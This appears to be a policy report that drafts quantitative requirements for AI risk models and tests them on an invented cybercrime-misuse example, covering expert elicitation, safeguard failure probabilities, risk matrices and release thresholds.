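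*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field that followed a workshop with 22 experts, describes two other designs. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, sorting harms into bands of likelihood and severity instead of giving point probabilities. Jackson's team has proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. The network can include defenders' controls, but its size is a problem because a variable with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 rows of probabilities.

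Developers' frameworks contain nothing comparable because they set thresholds for capabilities. Most of the evidence on whether a quantitative requirement can be met therefore comes from SaferAI, where several of Jackson's co-authors also work.

Each draft below follows the form of nuclear requirements, with a capitalised verb and an output that a reviewer can look for. The figures in them, such as 90% intervals and five experts, are starting points for a committee to debate.

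### Unit and period

None of the four sources specifies both a unit and a time period. NIST lists likelihood and magnitude without a unit or a time period. The EU code gives an example in euros but no time period, and SaferAI includes "per year" in its glossary but not in its criterion.

> EXPRESS each risk estimate per calendar year, in deaths, serious injuries or US dollars, both as a total and as the increase over the same scenario without the model.

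In the invented example above, the total is $22.5 million and the increase is $12.5 million, and a developer that could choose would report the increase. Loss of control has no scenario without the model, so its total and increase are the same.

SaferAI's nine cyber models show that analysts can meet this requirement in dollars. Dollars are a good unit for ransomware but a poor one for espionage, because the victim may never put a price on what it lost. A dollar figure would also leave out a patient's death caused by a hospital system outage, so the draft names three units.

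### A probability and a severity with a range

SaferAI's criterion on risk models can be met with a description in words, and so can the EU code's. NIST's clause on measurement error covers test metrics, not the chance that a scenario happens. None of the three requires a numerical estimate of that chance with its uncertainty. This is the largest of the ten gaps, and the nuclear requirement DA-D3 is an obvious model for filling it.

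> For each scenario, PROVIDE a mean and a 90% interval for the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, and for the severity of the outcome.

The methodology paper shows one way to turn expert estimates into a mean. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Analysts then fit a curve to these estimates. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the curve's mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are its lower and upper bounds and m is the most likely value. With bounds of 10 and 200 and a most likely value of 20, the mean is about 48. A developer that used the best guess of 20 instead would understate the mean by more than half.

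The reported range has to be wide enough to be informative. In the cyber paper's ransomware scenario, a few very high estimates pulled the human experts' mean estimate of total risk above the middle 50% of the distribution. A developer that reported only that middle half would have given a range that excludes the mean.

### From test score to parameter

None of the four sources requires a developer to show how one test score becomes one probability. SaferAI's criterion 2.2.3 comes closest, since it requires a developer to show that its paired thresholds keep risk within tolerance, but a developer could do that without explaining the conversion. NIST's MEASURE 2.5 covers how far test results generalise. Jackson and colleagues call this missing link an "operationalization gap", because evaluators design tests to be repeatable and to compare models, whereas a risk model has to account for what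 happens against a defender who reacts.

> For each parameter that relies on a model evaluation, DOCUMENT the test, the score, the rule or judgement that turns the score into the parameter, and the main differences between the test and the real step.

Under SaferAI's rule, experts take a benchmark task, assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate the parameter for attackers who have that model. Repeating this for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a curve of the parameter against task difficulty. If experts put the chance of writing working malware at 10% for one task and 30% for a much harder one, a model whose ability is halfway between the two gets about 20%. In principle, the developer can then read a value for its next model off the curve without consulting the experts again.

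Murray and colleagues had to make awkward assumptions to apply this method in the cyber paper. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked the tasks and a human expert checked a subset. The method also assumes that a model that solves a hard task solves all the easier ones. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a harder task, which contradicts that assumption. The draft can't prevent these problems, but it would let a reviewer find each assumption.

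### Rules for expert judgement

The EU code lists expert panels as a source of information but doesn't regulate them. None of the clauses in the table has rules for choosing experts, questioning them or combining their answers.

> COLLECT each expert estimate from at least five people who did not develop the model, in two rounds separated by a discussion, and REPORT every individual answer with its reasoning.

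SaferAI followed a published procedure of this kind for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. According to the methodology paper, this work can take up to a month part-time for a single risk model.

Individual answers are worth reporting because an average would have hidden some odd ones. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same value for every level of AI capability. Experts can also share a bias. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), they may overrate a risk after a recent, high-profile failure, and a discussion round will not necessarily correct that.

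SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios because of the cost. In the one scenario that allowed a comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37 (1 / 0.3³), and the measured gap in total risk did exceed tenfold in some places. A standard could reasonably let simulated experts estimate probabilities, with a human check, but bar them from estimating the number of attackers or the damage. Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic worry that simulated experts are built on the same technology as the system whose danger they are estimating.

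### Failure probability of safeguards

Existing documents only partly cover this requirement. Under SaferAI's criterion, a developer states a target for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, not a measurement of how well they do. NIST calls for error rates, but only for tools that authenticate content. The EU code requires tests, but their results need not be probabilities. A bypass rate per attempt, as in the invented clause at the beginning of this report, is also insufficient because attackers try more than once.

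> For each safeguard credited in a scenario, ESTIMATE the probability that it fails against the scenario's attacker, over all the attempts that attacker would make, given that the earlier safeguards have failed.

The last condition prevents the common error of assuming that safeguards fail independently. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, 1% get through both when the failures are independent, but 10% get through when the same trick defeats both filters.

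Published work helps less here than on any of the previous points. SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, so they contain no figure for the effect of safeguards. The methodology paper, however, cites a proposal to combine evidence about threats and about the safeguards on a model's online interface into one estimate. Caputo and colleagues propose a risk budget, in which a developer may choose any mix of safeguards that lowers total risk far enough. This requires knowing how often each safeguard fails. In their example, with figures they call arbitrary, a new refusal technique cuts successful misuse by 10% and costs $500,000.

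### Adding up across scenarios and models

Only the EU code requires a developer to judge its overall risk, and it doesn't specify how. No source covers adding up risk across several models from the same developer, let alone across developers.

> SUM the frequencies of all modelled scenarios over every model the developer has in use, COUNT only once any event that belongs to several scenarios, and LIST the known scenarios left out of the total.

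Nobody has shown that this can be done for AI. The cyber paper reports its nine losses separately. The main technical obstacle is dependence between parameters. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The number of pairs to check grows quickly, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten.

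Ignoring dependence between steps can greatly lower the estimated chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts think each has either an 80% or a 20% chance of success, with both equally likely. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If they all depend on one uncertain capability, so that all five are at 80% or all at 20%, it succeeds 16% of the time. SaferAI reduces the problem by tying the steps to the same benchmark scores and using one expert's answers for a whole simulated attack. It left out copulas, which are statistical tools for linking uncertain quantities, to keep the method simple.

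A total across scenarios will also be too low if any scenarios are missing, and participants in Jackson's workshop thought that many current methods effectively give lower bounds. The draft ends with a list for this reason.

Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all developers together. If ten developers each stay within a limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 years, and the risks are independent, the public faces about one in 100 years. A regulator could add up the risks only if all ten developers reported them in the same unit. It would also have to allow for attackers who switch models, since the ten developers might otherwise each count the same group.

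### A tolerance with a decision rule

SaferAI's criterion requires a numerical risk tolerance but has no rule for what happens when a model exceeds it. The EU code has such a rule but lets developers choose how to express the tolerance.

> Before training begins, SET a limit on the annual probability of exceeding each of at least three levels of harm. WITHHOLD the model if the upper end of the 90% interval for any of these probabilities is above its limit.

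Using the upper end of the interval penalizes developers with poor evidence, who have wide intervals and can narrow them only by gathering more evidence. Caputo and colleagues take much the same position with their safety buffers, which shrink as measurement improves and should be larger in higher risk tiers.

Aviation shows that a regulator can work with a numerical limit. US guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The methodology paper outlines how to apply a general limit on AI risk to one risk model. The steps are to work out what share of the wider risk the modelled scenario represents, scale the limit to match, derive how well safeguards must work, and measure whether they do. If ransomware attacks on small companies were a tenth of all cyber risk, a cyber risk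 limit of $100 million a year would become $10 million a year for that scenario.

SaferAI's published results could not yet be checked against the draft, however, because they describe uncertainty about the average annual loss and not the spread of losses from one year to the next. An average of $10 million could come from a hundred attacks that cost $100,000 each, or from a 1% chance of a single attack that costs $1 billion. Only the second case matters for a limit on the probability of losing more than $500 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that they probably underestimate risk where rare, extreme losses dominate. They name a second layer of simulation as a possible extension, and checking results against the limit would require it.

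Caputo and colleagues also object to companies choosing the limit. They think public deliberation and governments should determine how much risk is acceptable. If a government supplied the figures, the draft would still work with "SET" changed to "APPLY".

### Grades of rigor

None of the four sources has an equivalent of the nuclear capability categories. The closest are SaferAI's seven-step scale and the EU code's ranking of the state of the art above best practice.

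> For Category I, the analyst must assign each parameter to an order-of-magnitude band and state the reason. For Category II, the analyst must estimate each parameter in any scenario that contributes at least 10% of the total, giving a mean and a 90% interval based on data or a structured expert procedure.

The bands in Wisakanto's adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment come close to Category I. SaferAI's ransomware scenario shows that Category II is possible but takes a lot of work. The 10% cut-off limits that work to the scenarios that matter. Rodriguez and colleagues use a similar rule in their cost-based method, which the methodology paper describes. They define a bottleneck as any step that takes at least a tenth of an attacker's resources.

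Grades also let a regulator match the effort required to the decision a risk model informs. Jackson and colleagues argue that the same model can be good enough for deciding which safeguard to build first but too weak for deciding whether to release. But a higher grade shouldn't simply mean more steps. Experts at their workshop doubted that extra detail is justified when data are sparse, because it makes results more sensitive to poorly grounded assumptions.

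### Outside review of the risk model

The review requirement exists in SaferAI's criterion 1.3.3. The EU code's outside evaluators test the AI model, and its assurance clause covers the process. A drafter only needs to specify who may review, what the reviewers see and what they produce.

A requirement for independent review could be worded: "Engage reviewers who have had no paid role in building the model or the estimate, give them every scenario, parameter and source, and publish their verdict on each requirement."

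One small test suggests that such a review can catch mistakes. SaferAI gave one expert twelve baseline probabilities to check, after falsifying three of them and their rationales. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would have a 5% chance of catching all three.

Full access is also risky, because a detailed scenario for a biological attack is partly a set of instructions. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which trusted technical bodies get the details and everyone else gets the broad findings. They also say that an organisation should not help a developer and later audit it, and they mention assigning evaluators at random so that developers can't pick a lenient one.

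### Checking old estimates against incidents

The EU code's forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier can be scored afterwards, and NIST suggests minimum contents for incident reports. But none of the four sources requires a developer to go back and check whether a risk estimate was right.

> At least once a year, COMPARE the number of events predicted for each scenario with the number recorded, after allowing for unreported events, and REVISE the estimate if the recorded number falls outside its 90% interval.

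Checking a risk model's predictions against reported incidents is feasible for common attacks. If a model predicts 40 successful attacks in a year and victims report about one in five, the developer should expect about eight reports. If the model were right, the probability of two or fewer would be about 1%, so seeing that few would be good evidence that something in the model is wrong. The same check is nearly useless for rare catastrophes, because ten years without one would be likely whether the annual rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

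No published AI risk model has passed such a check. Jackson and colleagues explain that the catastrophes have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and estimates of damage vary a lot between sources. It will also soon be hard to find a baseline of attackers who don't use AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, a trial that measures how much a language model helps novice hackers could confirm or contradict a single parameter. Their workshop participants wanted updates after substantive changes, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates, so the annual comparison is a minimum.

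### Would the numbers mislead?

A sceptic can accept that all ten drafts are checkable and still think that the result would do harm. Nobody can validate the most important figure, the probability of a catastrophe, because it depends on guesses about how many people want to cause mass harm and how good they are at it. In the one scenario where SaferAI compared human and simulated experts, the estimates of total risk differed more than tenfold in places, although both groups were estimating the same factors of the same attack. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, and one panel estimates 1 in 300 while another estimates 1 in 3,000. The release would then depend on which panel the developer had hired, and the developer has billions of dollars at stake. The number would also leave out every scenario that nobody thought of, yet a board or a minister would treat it as the whole risk. Once it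 was below the limit, nobody would be under pressure to look further. Nobody mistakes the word "high" for a measurement, vague as it is. On this view, people who need to know whether a model is safe would be better off being told that nobody can say.

Advocates of numbers answer that developers already make these estimates implicitly. A developer that calls a risk "moderate" and releases the model has decided that the probability is low enough. If it would not release at 10% a year, it must believe that the figure is below 10%, but the label doesn't show how far below. Two experts who both write "unlikely" may mean 1% and 20%. The tenfold gap between SaferAI's panels is known only because both gave numbers. Had each written "moderate uplift", readers would have assumed they agreed. Numerical predictions are also easier to check. In the methodology paper's example, a risk model predicts a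 tenfold rise in damage but real losses stay flat, so somebody has to review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could be defended after almost any outcome. Even an inaccurate estimate of total risk can be useful, because risk models that disagree about the size of a loss may agree on which safeguard would reduce it most.

Supporters and critics of quantifying AI risk can both cite the nuclear industry. In 1975 the NRC published the first large study to estimate the probability of a reactor catastrophe, 27 years before the first standard for such estimates. Supporters note that analysts had to publish imperfect figures before anyone could standardise them. Critics reply that, unlike a general-purpose model, a reactor has a fixed design and engineers could list most of the ways it fails.

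The reply is convincing about publishing estimates, because withholding a number makes errors harder to find without reducing anyone's uncertainty. The objection has more force when a release depends on the estimate, because the developer then gains from choosing a lower one. The draft on tolerance would therefore need another rule requiring the developer to obtain estimates from two panels working separately before a release decision, and to treat the limit as exceeded if the estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

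## One risk estimate judged by all four sources

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a model that could help criminals carry out serious cyberattacks. All figures here are invented. Without the model, criminals make 200 attempts a year, of which 5% succeed. Each successful attack causes €20 million of damage, so victims lose €200 million a year. The developer expects the model to raise attempts to 300 a year and the success rate to 7%, which would increase annual losses by €220 million to €420 million. It also expects its safeguards to prevent 60% of that increase, leaving €88 million a year in added losses. The developer tolerates up to €100 million a year in added losses.

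The developer is unsure about the attempts, the success rate and the safeguards, so it gives each a low and a high value.

| | Without the model | Low end | Central | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Success rate | 5% | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Yearly loss at €20 million per success | €200 million | €200 million | €420 million | €1,200 million |
| Added by the model | – | €0 | €220 million | €1,000 million |
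| Share that safeguards remove | – | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Added loss that remains | – | €0 | €88 million | €700 million |

Murray and colleagues model gangs that seek ransoms of about $100,000 from small companies and about $1 million from large ones. The €20 million per attack must therefore include downtime and recovery, or cover only the worst attacks. Murray and colleagues also cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars in total. If the total is $200 billion, €88 million is less than 0.1% of it, so nobody could find this model's effect in the overall statistics.

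The weakest baseline figure is the number of attempts, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they detect. If criminals made 400 attempts and succeeded in 2.5% of them, there would still be 10 successful attacks a year. But the estimated loss with the model would then depend on how the developer expresses the model's effect. It stays at €420 million if the model multiplies the success rate by 1.4, but rises to €540 million if the model adds two percentage points.

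### Why the range is too wide

The €700 million figure assumes three bad outcomes at once: many more attempts, a much higher success rate and weak safeguards. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is only 0.8% (0.2³). A range from €0 to €700 million therefore makes the estimate look more uncertain than it is.

A Monte Carlo simulation corrects for this. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the loss and repeats the process thousands of times. A small version can be done by hand by giving each of the three inputs a 20% chance of its low value, a 60% chance of its central value and a 20% chance of its high value, then working out all 27 combinations. The resulting 90% interval runs from €8 million to €364 million, about half as wide as the original range. The added loss has a 36% chance of exceeding the tolerance.

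The mean is €115 million, well above the €88 million that comes from multiplying the best guesses. The high values for attempts and success rate lie further from the central values than the low ones do, and this pulls the average up.

The narrower interval depends on the inputs being independent, which is doubtful. A model that raises success rates probably also attracts more criminals. If all three inputs always moved together, the loss would be €0, €88 million or €700 million, and the mean would be €193 million.

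### Central estimate or upper bound

| Figure that the developer compares with €100 million | Amount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses multiplied together | €88 million | Pass |
| Mean | €115 million | Fail |
| Upper end of the 90% interval | €364 million | Fail |
| All high values combined | €700 million | Fail |

A developer that writes "the estimated loss is within our tolerance" could be referring to any of these figures, so it has to choose one before it sees the results.

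The mean suits someone who cares about total harm over many releases, because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out if the estimates are sound. The upper end of the interval protects the public better when the developer knows little. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives some support for using the upper end, since its recitals include the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The chapter doesn't specify the size of its safety margin, which can decide the result. Adding 10% to the central figure gives €97 million, which passes, and adding 15% gives €101 million, which fails.

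But an upper-bound rule can block the safer of two models. Suppose one model has a mean added loss of €60 million and an interval from €10 million to €150 million, while another has a mean of €95 million and an interval from €90 million to €99 million. Under the rule, the developer would have to withhold the first and could release the second. The rule also gives developers an incentive to report an interval that is too narrow, so it works only if someone outside the company checks it.

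In the cybercrime case, the mean is slightly over the limit and the upper end is far over it. If safeguards removed 66% of the addition on average, instead of 60%, the mean would fall to €97 million. To bring the upper end within the limit, the developer would need much stronger safeguards or much better evidence.

### A register entry and an action log

A developer that follows ISO/IEC 23894 could record the whole case in its risk register like this:

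> Risk: criminals misuse the new model for cyberattacks. Likelihood: medium. Consequence: high. Treatment: request filters and account monitoring. Owner: head of security. Next review: when business conditions change.

ISO defines risk by its effect on the organisation's own objectives, so a "high" rating could refer to lawsuits and lost customers. The developer need not record the €88 million in harm to victims anywhere, and could file the same entry if the figure were €700 million.

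Under the NIST profile, the developer would have more to write down:

| Item | Log entry |
|---|---|
| MAP 5.1 | Cyber misuse: likelihood moderate, magnitude high, based on incident reports |
| MS-2.6-007 | Staff tried to get around the filters in March and sent their findings to the engineers |
| MS-1.1-009 | Not measured: number of extra attacks. Reason: no data |
| GV-1.3-002 | Minimum: the model refuses 90% of test requests for malware. Result: 93%, release approved |
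| GV-1.3-007 | Plan to halt deployment is on file |

A reviewer could check the 93%, but it is a refusal rate on test requests and doesn't show how much of the added loss the safeguards remove. The log also leaves out the number of attempts, and that number alone can change the verdict. With 500 attempts and every other input at its central value, the remaining loss is €200 million, twice the tolerance.

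### What fits in one matrix cell

Under Measure 3.4 of the EU code, a signatory could report the case as "moderate" or place it in a cell of a risk matrix. Even a cell with numerical bounds can cover very different risks. In a cell labelled "1–10% × €100 million to €1 billion", the expected loss ranges from €1 million (1% of €100 million) to €100 million (10% of €1 billion). Two developers could therefore report the same cell when one model's expected loss is 100 times the other's.

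It is also unclear whether the case belongs in this cell. The developer estimated about four extra successful attacks a year, whereas a cell describes one event with one probability. An expected loss of €88 million could be an 8.8% chance of losing €1 billion, which fits the cell, or an 88% chance of losing €100 million, which doesn't.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with such matrices and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. One problem is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. Another is risk inversion, in which the smaller risk gets the higher rating. For example, a 9% chance of losing €900 million has an expected loss of €81 million and falls in the cell above. A 1.5% chance of losing €1.2 billion has an expected loss of €18 million but falls in the next cell up in severity.

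Some organisations number the rows and columns of a risk matrix and multiply the two numbers to score a risk. Suppose each step on either scale is a tenfold increase. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 2 scores 4, and so does one with likelihood 1 and severity 4. The second is typically ten times larger, because it is one step less likely but two steps more severe. Since each cell spans a factor of 100, two risks that score 4 can differ by a factor of 1,000. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on IT security, reports a factor of almost 1,000 for a matrix with the kind of values found in standards.

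People who use matrices also tend to avoid the ends of the scale, which is called centring bias. On a five-step scale, a developer that is unsure about cybercrime will probably choose "moderate". A review in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, lists this bias among the known flaws of matrices. The review covered 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices as a best practice.

A matrix is still a quick way to sort a long list of risks and pick out those that need a proper estimate. It is a poor basis for a release decision, because the developer can't tell from a matrix how close the risk is to the limit.

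### The rater's score sheet

A rater using SaferAI's criteria would grade the developer's safety framework, not the €88 million estimate. Suppose the framework contains one relevant sentence: "We accept no more than €100 million a year in added losses from cybercrime." The scores below are invented.

| Criterion | The rater's reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1.1: tolerance at least in words | Clear limit for cybercrime, none for other risks | 50% |
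| 2.1.1.2: tolerance at least partly in numbers | Same sentence, same gap | 50% |
| 2.1.1.3: tolerance fully in numbers | One figure that merges probability and severity | 25% |
| 2.2.2.2.2: numerical target for safeguards against misuse | Nothing found | 0% |

Another rater might score the third criterion higher, since an expected loss is probability multiplied by severity. To score higher on all three tolerance criteria, the developer would have to add limits for its other risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks in economic damage and chemical and biological risks in deaths. A fully numerical tolerance for every risk could earn full marks on all three criteria, which together make up 7% of the total weight.

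The developer would get the same marks if its estimate were €700 million, or if it had never made one.

### The draft requirements applied to the case

Four of the ten draft requirements can turn the €88 million pass into a fail.

| Draft requirement | What it adds to the case | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and period | A total of €288 million a year beside the increase of €88 million | None, if the tolerance covers only the increase |
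| Mean and range | A mean of €115 million and an interval of €8–364 million | Fail |
| From test score to parameter | A record of how a test score became a 7% success rate | None, unless the record exposes an error |
| Expert judgement | Every expert's answer on attempts and success | None, unless the answers conflict |
| Failure of safeguards | The share of attackers stopped over all their tries | Fail, if attackers try twice |
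| Adding up | Losses from the developer's other models and scenarios | Fail, if they exceed €12 million |
| Tolerance and decision rule | The probability of very large losses | Fail, if the damage is uneven enough |
| Grades of rigor | A minimum level of detail | No verdict at Category I |
| Outside review | A verdict on each input | None, unless the reviewers reject an input |
| Comparison with incidents | A check after one year | Too late for the first release |

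The draft on safeguards matters if the 60% comes from a test in which each attacker made one try. If tries are independent, a filter that stops 60% of single tries will stop both tries by the same attacker only 36% of the time, and the remaining loss is €141 million.

For the draft on tolerance, suppose that one attack in every 100 costs €1.01 billion and the rest cost €10 million each, which keeps the average at €20 million. With 4.4 extra successful attacks a year, the annual chance of at least one billion-euro attack would be about 4%. With 35, the high-end figure, it would be about 30%. If the limit for such a loss were 1% a year, the model would fail even on the central figures. Murray and colleagues think that decision-makers may prefer this kind of probability to an expected loss.

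At Category I, the inputs would be bands such as 100–1,000 attempts, a 1–10% success rate and €10–100 million of damage. Losses with the model could therefore range from €10 million to €10 billion. That estimate would be enough to decide that cybercrime deserves more work, but not to decide whether to release the model.

### Signs of a poor estimate

A reviewer who receives an estimate like this one should look for the following:

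- The developer hasn't defined an attempt. One phishing campaign can reach thousands of targets, so multiplying the number of campaigns by a success rate per target gives a meaningless figure.
- The developer subtracts the effect of safeguards twice. If testers measured the 7% success rate with the filters switched on, taking off another 60% is wrong, and the added loss is €220 million.
- The result is just under the limit and depends on one soft number. In this case, the central figure passes only if safeguards remove at least 55% of the addition. A reviewer should ask for the evidence behind the 60%, since recent reports suggest to Murray and colleagues that determined attackers can still get at most of what AI models can do.
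- The range is symmetrical, for example "€88 million, plus or minus €50 million". Numbers of attacks and amounts of damage can be several times higher than expected but can't fall below zero, so a realistic range usually extends further upwards.
- The data are old. Murray and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may not reflect the current situation, since ransom payments and costs can change sharply from year to year.
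- Defenders do nothing in response. This makes the estimate too high if companies use the same model to find and fix their weaknesses, and Murray and colleagues list it as a limitation of their own work.
- The baseline is zero. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant's control systems, any multiplier applied to past attempts gives zero, however much the model helps. The developer has to estimate the number of new attackers directly.
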